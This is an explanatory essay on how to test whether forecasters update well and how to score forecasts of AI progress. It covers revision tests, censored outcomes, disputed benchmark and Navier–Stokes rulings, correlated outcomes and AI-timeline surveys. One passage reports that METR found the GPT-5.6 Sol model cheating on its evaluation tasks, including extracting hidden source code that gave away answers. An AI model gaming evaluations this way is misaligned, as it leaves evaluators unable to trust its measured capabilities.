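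Fowler and colleagues tried both tests on forecasts of a snowstorm in January 2016, revised every hour for 13 hours. For one patch of predicted snowfall, the revisions changed sign only once, which would happen less than 4% of the time if their order were random. The correlation between successive revisions of the same patch was 0.30, which was not statistically significant. So the two tests can disagree about the same series, even one with a dozen revisions.

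The invented forecaster has only three revisions, of −10, −8 and −6 years. The runs test requires at least two runs, and these revisions form only one because they all go in the same direction. The test therefore cannot be applied to the pattern that makes people suspicious. Three other defensible calculations give quite different answers. The correlation between successive revisions is 0 when measured around the average revision of −8, because subtracting the average removes any steady drift. Fitting Nordhaus's equation to the two available pairs of revisions gives a β of 1, or 0.78 if α is forced to be zero.

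Fowler and colleagues also view a run of revisions in one direction more favorably than economists do. They say that large, consistent updates usually mean a forecast is responding properly to recent information, and they worry more about large revisions that go back and forth. This is reasonable for a single storm, since a coherent forecaster can have such a run. But economists are right that if runs recur across hundreds of storms, and each revision helps predict the next, the forecasts could be better.

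Forecasters who want to appear steady can also produce a positive β. Fowler and colleagues note that weather services encourage their forecasters to keep public forecasts consistent unless a large change is warranted. A forecaster who privately thinks the chance of snow has risen from 20% to 60% may publish 40% now and 60% later. Someone who forecasts AI progress and has a reputation to protect might also move her predicted dates in stages, so that later revisions continue in the same direction as the first.

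### Comparing errors with revisions

A test on revisions alone cannot show that the forecasts are heading towards the truth. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, introduced what has become the usual way of finding out. It compares each revision with the error that remains after it:

outcome − F(t) = c + K × [F(t) − F(t−1)] + noise

The test requires at least two forecasts of each event and the outcome, for many events. Suppose a forecaster has just raised her inflation forecast from 2% to 3%. If K is positive, inflation tends to come in above 3% after such a revision, so she has underreacted, while a negative K means it tends to come in below 3% and she has overreacted. If K is zero, the revision does not help predict the remaining error.

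K measures how far she falls short. If she covers a share g of the distance the evidence warrants, her revision is g of that distance and her expected error is the remaining 1 − g, so K = (1 − g)/g. The forecaster who always goes halfway has a K of 1, so a listener should move her forecast further by an amount equal to her last revision. A forecaster who covers four-fifths of the distance has a K of 0.25.

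Colin's blending of weather forecasts is the same calculation in different notation. If a is the weight on the newer forecast, the blend equals the newer forecast plus (a − 1) times the revision, so K is a − 1 when c is set to zero. The best weight was about five-eighths, which gives a K of about −3/8. By this measure, the Eta model's 12-hour forecasts overreacted. If the d(prog)/dt rule had worked, K would have been positive.

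Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied their test to American and international data on professional forecasters and other groups. They found widespread signs of information rigidity, meaning that people receive news late or in unclear form. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to both individual and average forecasts of many economic and financial quantities. The average forecast again underreacted to news, but individual forecasters typically overreacted.

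*Intrinsic expectations persistence* (Fuhrer, 2019) reports that individual forecasters keep their revised forecasts too close to their earlier ones, instead of overreacting to new information. Fuhrer finds this in every survey he examined and at every forecast horizon, for inflation, unemployment, interest rates and growth. His individual-level data also contradict the two standard accounts of information rigidity. Economists therefore disagree about whether individual forecasters overreact, so an AI forecaster can't just look up the correct K.

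K may also change over time. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, a post by a co-author of the economist Roman Frydman, describes their tests of two such equations on American inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021. They conclude that forecasters did not make the same errors throughout. Hamill avoided this problem by freezing the weather model. A K estimated on forecasts from the 2010s might have the wrong sign for forecasts made today by different people using different methods.

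### Why a group can lag when its members overreact

It sounds impossible for every member of a group to move too far while the group's average moves too little, but simple arithmetic shows how it happens. Suppose two forecasters both expect inflation of 2%, and the true figure will be 4%. Each does her own research. One gets a reading of 5% and the other a reading of 3%. Neither can tell how much of her reading reflects the economy and how much is noise, so suppose that the best response is to go halfway from 2% to the reading. They overreact and go three-quarters of the way:

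| | Own reading | Best forecast given that reading | Actual forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 5% | 3.5% | 4.25% |
| Forecaster B | 3% | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| Average | 4% | 3% | 3.5% |

Both forecasts are further from 2% than they should be, yet their average of 3.5% is still short of 4%. Each forecaster has to discount her reading because it may be wrong. Averaging the readings cancels much of the noise, so the average justifies a larger response than any single reading does. The forecasters cannot respond that strongly because they have not seen each other's research.

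Forecasters do best to move halfway toward their readings if inflation varies around its starting forecast as much as the readings vary around the truth. In that case, over many such episodes with a large panel, K would be −1/3 for the individuals and +1/3 for their average. Someone who hears only Forecaster A should therefore reverse a third of her revision, lowering the forecast from 4.25% to 3.5%. Someone who hears only the average should add a third of the revision, raising the forecast from 3.5% to 4%. If every panel member had moved exactly halfway, K would be 0 for the individuals and 1 for their average, so a lagging average is not evidence that anyone on the panel is slow.

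Bordalo and colleagues explain their results with a model of this kind. Each forecaster in the model receives separate, noisy information and gives too much weight to the possibilities that the latest news has made more likely.

The result depends on the forecasters having separate information. If both had read the same published figure of 5%, both would have gone to 4.25%, and their average would have overreacted as much as they did. Much of the news about AI is public in this way, since thousands of forecasters see the same benchmark scores and product launches on the same day. A survey median that keeps moving earlier could therefore be lagging, if respondents mostly draw on what they see in their own work, or overshooting, if they mostly react to the same headlines. Economists' evidence on averages doesn't settle which explanation is right.

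### Comparing movement with uncertainty

A forecaster who changes her mind a great deal ought to be learning a great deal. Augenblick and Rabin, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2021, turned this idea into a test of probabilities. For a series of probabilities p(t) of one event, they define

movement = the sum of [p(t+1) − p(t)]² over all the revisions

uncertainty at time t = p(t) × [1 − p(t)].

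Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when the probability is 0.5, and it is zero when the probability is 0 or 1. For a coherent forecaster, the expected movement between any two dates equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the series runs until the event resolves, uncertainty falls to zero, so the expected movement over the whole series equals the initial uncertainty.

Two coin tosses illustrate how a forecast's average movement equals its initial uncertainty. Before the tosses, the probability of two heads is 0.25, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Half the time the first coin lands tails and the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. Otherwise it rises to 0.5, also a movement of 0.0625, and the second toss takes it to 0 or 1, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 for a total of 0.3125. The average of 0.0625 and 0.3125 is 0.1875, which matches the initial uncertainty.

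The reason is a short piece of algebra. Over a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals

[2 × p(t) − 1] × [p(t) − p(t+1)].

The forecaster already knows the first bracket at time t, and the second averages zero because her probabilities are a martingale, so the product averages zero too. The product is positive when a probability above 0.5 falls or one below 0.5 rises, so excess movement means the forecaster keeps drifting back towards 50%. People who overreact to news or forget what they knew before typically do this. Too little movement is typical of people who underreact, or who read new evidence as support for what they already believe.

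Consider a forecaster who gives an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 before it happens:

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

She moved by 0.33 against an initial uncertainty of 0.25, and most of the excess came from the fall to 0.4. This proves nothing about her, because a coherent forecaster's movement equals the initial uncertainty only on average, and any one series can be higher or lower. Augenblick and Rabin work out how large the movement has to be before a single series is suspicious. For a coherent forecaster who starts at 0.5, the chance of a movement above 5 is at most 5%, since a higher chance would push the average movement above 0.25. They also prove tighter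 limits and suspect that the true 5% cutoff is about 1.31, which is still about four times her total.

A single series can never fail the test by moving too little. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and the chance of one before polling day is 50%. If he avoids gaffes, a coherent observer's probability that he wins rises from 0.5 to 1 in small daily steps. Fifty steps of 0.01 would give a total squared movement of 0.005, a fiftieth of the expected amount, yet the observer has a 50% chance of seeing such a rise.

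The test becomes useful with many series. The geopolitical forecasters who moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified made 593,218 forecasts about 291 events. The excess rises to 32% when the final outcomes are left out. Excess movement was fairly stable among people who forecast more often than average, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two halves of the year. This suggests that a listener could learn how much to discount a particular forecaster, given a long enough record. Overreaction isn't universal, since a computer program's estimates of baseball teams' chances moved about 7% too little during 11,753 games. Prices on a large sports betting market moved about 5% too much, but much of that excess may have been trading noise.

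Augenblick and Rabin also simulated people with known biases to measure how many series of forecasts a test needs to detect them. They gave each simulated person a long run of evidence and set every test's false-positive rate to about 5%. With 100 series, their test detected a mild underreaction 63% of the time, while a test of each revision against the last detected it only 14% of the time. With ten series, the rates were 13% and 8%. Ten long series from one person would be unusual in AI forecasting, and even then either test would probably miss a moderate bias.

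The test can also miss drift in one direction. If everyone in a sample moved from 0.5 to 0.75, they should have been at 0.75 from the start, but the test finds nothing because the movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.0625. Checking whether the average revision is zero works better in such cases. When the simulated forecasters wrongly started at 0.6 instead of 0.5, this check detected the error 52% of the time with 100 series, against 6% for the movement test. The average revision is therefore the first thing to check for anyone who suspects that AI forecasters keep starting with dates that are too late and moving them earlier.

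Passing the test does not show that a forecaster is well informed. Augenblick and Lazarus (2023) point out in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices* that the equality requires only the martingale property, which a forecaster can satisfy while ignoring some of the evidence. Someone who says 0.5 until the result of a fair coin toss is announced has a movement of 0.25 and passes, regardless of what she could have learned by reading the news.

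Augenblick and Rabin show that a version of the test also works for dates if the forecaster states her variance, the average squared distance of the outcome from her mean. Suppose her mean arrival date is 2040 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and a year later her standard deviation is 8 years. Her variance has fallen from 100 to 64. On average, the square of her revision should equal the fall of 36, so a shift of about 6 years either way would be typical. If forecasters like her usually shifted by 12 years for the same fall in variance, they would be overreacting. The test doesn't work for published medians, and it works poorly for forecasts like Eli Lifland's, whose long tail of late dates would dominate the variance.

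### Which tests need outcomes

Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test can't be run until the outcome arrives, because the forecast error is unknown until then. Any test of whether extrapolating a trend makes a forecast more accurate, such as Hamill's, must also wait for the outcome. These are the tests that provide evidence on whether forecasts are trending towards the truth.

Nordhaus's comparison of successive revisions, the runs test and the check on the average revision can be run once there are enough forecasts. So can the movement test, since the equality holds between any two dates, although its simplest version needs series that have resolved. Someone with a good archive of AI forecasts could run these tests today. They would show whether the next revision is predictable, but a forecaster whose revisions are unpredictable may still be wrong by decades.

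Testing early can make a coherent forecaster appear to update badly, as in the example of a milestone with a 10% chance of arriving each year. Her probability fell from 65% to 41% over five years in which the milestone did not arrive. If a researcher tests only series like hers, in which the milestone has not arrived, each revision is about 1.11 times the one before, so Nordhaus's test makes her look slow to update. The movement test instead makes her appear to overreact, because her movement was 0.012 while her uncertainty rose by 0.015. Both apparent faults disappear when the sample includes the cases in which the milestone arrived and her probability jumped to 1. For AGI, there are no such cases yet.

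## What late, disputed and few outcomes do to a test

AGI has not arrived, but smaller AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, company revenues and mathematical proofs, already have outcomes. Researchers could use these now to compare forecast errors with forecast revisions. The results could still mislead, because the outcomes that arrive early are not typical, people dispute some, and many may share a single cause.

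### Late outcomes

A question about whether AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2030 can resolve yes on any day before then, but it can resolve no only once 2030 is over. Until then, statisticians call a milestone that has not arrived *censored*, meaning that its outcome is not yet known. They use the same word for a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends.

Anyone who scores only the resolved questions is therefore scoring the cases in which AI moved quickly, and this favours forecasters who expected it to. Take 100 milestones, all with a deadline at the end of 2030. Forecaster A gives each a 60% chance and forecaster B gives each 30%. By the end of 2027, 20 have arrived, and by the end of 2030, 30 have. Their average Brier scores are:

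| Questions scored | A (60%) | B (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| The first 20 to arrive | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| All 100, after the deadline | 0.30 | 0.21 |

A's final score is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30, and B's is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A would have beaten B only if more than 45 milestones had arrived. Someone who gave every milestone 100% would have had a perfect score of 0 at the end of 2027 and a very poor 0.70 three years later.

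The same bias affects tests of revisions. Suppose A had started at 40% and moved up to 60% before any of the milestones arrived. On the first 20, the revision improves her score from 0.36 to 0.16. On all 100, it worsens her score from 0.22 to 0.30. Any upward revision would improve her score on the first 20, because a higher probability always scores better on an event that has happened. So a researcher who tests only resolved milestones will conclude that every forecaster who moved towards faster progress was right to do so.

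Forecasts of quantities have a similar problem, because a count of misses made before the deadline will tend to find too many forecasts that were too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026, although many were for the end of 2026 or for 2030. He had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September, so he already knew that his forecast was too low. Nobody could yet have called a forecast of 99% too high, because the best score could still rise until the last day. The one forecast on which Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic, $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies, was also still open when he wrote.

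The simplest remedy is to score at a fixed date. The researcher picks a date, such as the end of 2027, and scores every milestone on whether it arrived by then, including those that did not. Forecasters must have given a separate probability for that date. If A gave each of the 100 milestones a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, B gave each 10%, and 20 arrived, A scores 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.17 and B also scores 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.17. A's large early lead came entirely from leaving out the 80 milestones that had not arrived.

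Scoring forecasts at a fixed date excludes long-range questions, which are often the ones that matter. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for political and economic forecasts up to 25 years ahead. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, reports that only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due when he published his results in 2005. The forecasts he reported as "long-term" were mostly for three to five years ahead. A forecaster who does well over two years may do badly over ten, and a test at a fixed early date can't show this.

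### Near misses and whole date distributions

Scoring at a single deadline also penalizes forecasters for near misses. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the event came a week late. They propose collecting a probability for every date instead of just one date. A researcher can then score each probability against what had happened by that date and average the scores.

Suppose a milestone arrives on 5 January 2028. A bold forecaster had thought it very likely by the end of 2027, and a cautious one had thought it unlikely even by 2030:

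| Deadline | Arrived by then? | Bold forecast | Brier score | Cautious forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | No | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| End of 2027 | No | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| End of 2028 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| End of 2029 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| End of 2030 | Yes | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Average | | | 0.16 | | 0.37 |

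On the 2027 deadline alone, the cautious forecaster wins, with a score of 0.01 against the bold forecaster's 0.64. Over the whole curve the bold forecaster wins easily, as she should, because her forecast was off by five days and his was off by years. Monthly deadlines would make the score smoother still, because an outcome arriving five days late would affect one of 60 deadlines and change the bold forecaster's average by only 0.01.

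This method also reduces the bias from late outcomes, provided the researcher includes every milestone at each deadline that has passed. Later deadlines still can't be scored, so at the end of 2027 the researcher has only the top two rows of the table, and the cautious forecaster is ahead. The method also requires more answers from forecasters. If they give only three, as Zhang and colleagues' respondents did, a score at a date far from those answers would partly reflect the curve chosen to fit them rather than what the person believed.

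A test should treat narrow misses and narrow hits alike. People readily excuse a bold forecast when the event comes five days after the deadline, but few would discount one when the event comes five days before it. Scoring the forecast's whole probability curve over possible dates corrects for both.

### Disputed outcomes

Sometimes people agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether a forecast came true. This ambiguity now affects several of the measurements AI forecasters use most.

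In June 2026, METR (2026) reported its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon at a 50% success rate depended on what it did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
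|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

It takes about 4.6 doublings to get from 11.3 to 270 hours. The choice of scoring rule therefore changes the estimate by a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of four months per doubling, and by more than two and a half years at the older pace of seven months. Whether Sol set a record also depends on the scoring rule. At 11.3 hours, it is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A forecaster who had given a 70% chance to a horizon above 24 hours would score 0.49 on the lowest estimate and 0.09 on either of the others.

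METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. This is sensible for judging how dangerous a model is. But if someone settled a forecasting question this way, the outcome would depend partly on the fitted trend they meant to test.

Two scores for the same model can also differ when nobody cheats. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. A model takes it through a harness, the software that presents the puzzles and carries out the model's moves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The foundation uses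 the lower figure to compare models. Both scores are correct, so a forecasting question about whether an AI would pass 90% has no clear answer unless it specifies the harness.

Test questions can be faulty. In June 2026, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors don't change the result of Todd's 32% forecast, which AI had already beaten on the uncorrected problems, but they could greatly affect the result of his forecast of 97% in 2030. If the answer key were wrong for 4% of problems, an AI that solved every problem correctly would score 96%, and the forecast would fail.

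A modest rate of wrong rulings can hide the effect being tested for. To detect a forecaster who updates too slowly, Lewis checks whether events the forecaster puts at 80% happen more often than that. Suppose they happen 90% of the time, but one ruling in ten is wrong, in either direction. They will be recorded as happening 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and the forecaster will look almost perfectly calibrated.

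### Whether AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether the equations allow a smooth flow to become infinitely fast at some point. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that they do. The company released a written proof and a version in Lean, a computer language that lets software check every logical step.

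The news reached the public as settled fact, for instance in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), published the same day. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said more cautiously that the problem had "apparently been settled".

Then mathematicians began to ask which problem OpenAI had solved. Its proof relies on a carefully contrived outside force that pushes the fluid. Clay had listed four acceptable forms of answer, and two allow such a force, as Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* explains. But most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no outside force, according to the science journalist Joseph Howlett (2026) in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett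 that "the Clay problem is settled" but the main problem is not. Three other mathematicians have since posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force.

In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

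On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a proof for a fluid with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported several days later that nobody outside the team was known to have confirmed that the proof's Lean code states the real problem. Some of the numerical evidence the proof needs was also still unreleased.

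The latest official word is the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December. It still speaks of "claims" that the Navier–Stokes problem has been settled, and it gives no ruling. Whether AI has solved the problem therefore depends on the wording of the question:

| What the question requires | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI company announces a proof | Yes, on 8 September 2026 |
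| A proof meets Clay's written problem statement | Probably yes, but Clay has not ruled |
| A proof covers a fluid with no outside force | Claimed on 20 November, with no known outside confirmation |
| Clay awards the prize | No, and impossible before September 2028 |

The date in the last row follows from Clay's rules. Clay will consider a solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians have generally accepted it (Infobae, *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende*, 2026).

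Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. If OpenAI's proof counts, his Brier score is 0.93² = 0.86, which is terrible. If the question requires a prize by the deadline, it will resolve no, and he will score 0.07² = 0.005, which is nearly perfect. Todd accepts that he was badly wrong.

### Written criteria, panels and parallel definitions

Forecasters can prevent some disputes by stating in advance what would make a forecast correct. Older forecasts often left this out. In its review, Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 prediction that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is specific enough to check without that discussion.

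Good criteria also specify the data source. A 1967 forecast gave a precise number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but Open Philanthropy found that the two available sources disagreed substantially and one counted only people aged 15 and over. A question about time horizons should likewise specify whose estimate counts, which set of tasks it uses and how it treats cheating.

Such criteria make a ruling easy to reproduce, but they take skill and time to write, may leave out what people cared about, and can't fix a poor measurement. Clay's problem statement was careful, yet it allowed a proof that many experts consider irrelevant. A question that specified METR's standard method would resolve at 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol without dispute, although METR doesn't trust that number.

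Resolution criteria also can't cover every case. The prediction-market question *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* requires either a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that Clay has accepted, plus evidence that an AI system generated the proof. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, on the same day as his Navier–Stokes paper. He had chosen the approach, and Anthropic's model Claude had then supplied key steps. Someone would still have to decide whether that much human help stops the proof from counting as AI-generated.

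A resolution panel can make such decisions. If Clay thinks a solution deserves detailed study, it will convene at least three people, including at least two experts in the field. It may also conclude that it cannot decide, as Infobae notes. The main drawback is delay. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and Clay awarded the prize in 2010, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026). A forecast that was right about the mathematics may therefore still be scored as wrong if the decision comes after its deadline.

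A panel can judge an outcome within weeks. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed a proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics. About two weeks later, a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee checked whether the Lean code corresponded to the problem, but said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. For a test of forecasts, it would be better if someone with no stake in the answer chose the panel, and if its members did not know who had forecast what.

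Relying on news reports instead of a panel is cheaper but less reliable. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists had certified the Riemann proof. Within days, Hindustan Times also reported that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the code states the real problem. The two statements may be compatible, but two people resolving the same question, each from a different article, could easily have ruled differently.

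Forecasters can also answer several versions of a question. For ARC-AGI-3, they might give one probability that a system will pass 90% on the standard harness and another that it will do so on any harness. Both versions would then have resolved cleanly, and the gap between a forecaster's two answers would show how much she thought the harness mattered. This takes forecasters more time, and it lets analysts pick the version that suits them. Analysts can guard against this by naming the main version beforehand. They should also count two versions of one question as a single outcome.

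### Few outcomes

Asking about many benchmarks does less to fix a shortage of outcomes than it seems to, because one cause can raise all the scores together. If a new training method makes models better at reasoning, they will probably improve at mathematics, programming and science questions in the same few months.

Much of the error in Todd's benchmark forecasts comes from one judgement about the trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and he often put his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, and he was too low on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark on which he expected 23% by the end of 2026 and AI reached 53% a year early. He also blames a mistake about how benchmark scores rise. Because the misses share much of their cause, counting each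 benchmark as a separate failure would exaggerate the evidence against him, just as counting each as a separate success would have exaggerated his skill if progress had slowed.

Statisticians measure this overlap by working out how many *independent* outcomes would carry as much information as the n outcomes they have:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose each outcome has variance v, and let r be the average correlation between pairs of outcomes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always go the same way. The average of n correlated outcomes has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), while the average of m independent ones has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of outcomes, m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

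With 20 questions and r = 0.5, the effective number is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r:

| Number of questions | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

A correlation of 0.5 can arise in a simple case. Suppose there is an even chance that a fast trend continues. If it does, each of 20 benchmark questions has an 85% chance of resolving yes, and if it doesn't, each has a 15% chance. A forecaster who knows this should say 50% to every question, which guarantees a score of 0.25. A forecaster who assumes the trend will continue and says 85% to every question can expect a score of about 0.13 if it does and 0.62 if it doesn't. Half the time, then, the second forecaster will beat the first by a wide margin on 20 questions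 only because the trend happened to continue.

The correction can also cast doubt on a result that looked secure. In the example of 100 milestones, B beat A because only 30 arrived, 15 fewer than the 45 that would have produced a tie. If the milestones are independent, the standard error of that 30% is 4.6 percentage points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But if r is even 0.1, the 100 milestones count as only about nine independent ones, and the standard error is 15 points. A's forecasts could then have been better than B's and looked worse because of a single unlucky slowdown.

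Researchers can deal with this by grouping questions that share a cause and counting each group roughly once. They can also ask about less closely related subjects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, even though many had underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. Researchers would learn more from a test that included both economic and benchmark questions than from one with twice as many benchmarks. But questions chosen for variety may be less relevant to the milestone people want to forecast, such as AGI.

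The correlation is also hard to measure. The shared cause has only one value in a given period, so a researcher with 20 benchmark results from 2026 can't tell from them alone whether progress on all 20 was fast for one reason or for 20 different ones. She would need results from several periods, some faster and some slower, but fast progress in one year often continues into the next, so consecutive years may not differ enough.

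## How forecasts of AI progress have moved, and how those that came due fared

The longest regular record of opinion on when AI will match humans comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces its latest survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019. The AI Futures Project is a much smaller group, but it revises its forecast dates several times a year.

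The table shows the date by which each source put the chance of its milestone at 50%. The AI Impacts dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round. It gives 2059 for the 2022 round, whereas *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, gives 2060.

| Forecaster and milestone | Made in | Date | Change of question, sample or method |
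|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, HLMI | 2016 | 2061 | First survey: 352 people from two conferences |
| AI researchers, HLMI | 2019 | 2060 | New sample of 289, weaker definition, new way of combining answers |
| AI researchers, HLMI | 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | New sample of 738, with the 2016 definition and method |
| AI researchers, HLMI | 2023 | 2047 | New sample of 2,778, from six venues instead of two |
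| AI researchers, HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 | New sample of 1,580, again from six venues |
| The 49 researchers asked twice, HLMI | 2016 | 2062 | Part of the 2016 sample, with answers combined by the 2019 method |
| The 49 researchers asked twice, HLMI | 2019 | 2076 | None |
| AI Futures Project, full coding automation | April 2025 | 2027 | Date in a scenario, not a median |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, Automated Coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 and early 2032 | Medians from a rebuilt model |
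| Kokotajlo and Lifland, Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | New METR task set, revised settings |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 and January 2030 | Two more methods, and an explicit condition that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible |

### The surveys of AI researchers

In eight years, the researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042. Portfolio describes this as the wait shrinking from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop come from the passage of time, and the other 19 come from a change of opinion.

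The change was also uneven. The date moved by only a year or two between 2016 and 2022, then by 12 or 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and by another five by December 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved only two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027, while the date for a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier. Researchers as a group had mostly become less confident that HLMI was far off, rather than more confident that it was about to arrive.

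These rounds did not follow the same people over time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that, for the first round, the survey team contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 21% replied. For the latest, the team invited 19,874 authors from six venues, and about 10% replied. The team thinks the latest survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Its answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so opinion may have changed since they were collected.

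AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions have stayed the same, so new wording probably can't explain why the forecast dates have moved earlier since 2022. But the wording has a large effect on the dates. Half the respondents say how many years it will take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the raw 2023 answers, set out in Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), the median respondent in the first group put the 50% point 20 years away, in 2043. The median respondent in the second group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, which puts the same point in 2063. The two groups answered the same question in the same month, and the 20-year gap between them is larger than the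 change in the surveys' forecasts since 2016.

The analyst's choices matter even more. AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In Adamczewski's tables, the 2023 answers produce three quite different dates:

| Question | Way of combining the answers | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | Average of the probabilities | 2047 |
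| All occupations | Average of the probabilities | 2110 |
| Both questions together | Median of the probabilities | 2073 |

Adamczewski prefers the last version but has very little confidence that taking the median is an improvement. He also finds that the HLMI date has received far more coverage than the date for occupations, so the public has mostly heard the earliest of the three.

So 2042 can't be read as the one date that AI researchers expect. The shift to earlier dates since 2022 is more believable than any single date, because AI Impacts combined the answers the same way in 2022 and 2023, and because the date for occupations also moved earlier, by 48 years to 2116 in 2023 and then to 2098 in the latest round.

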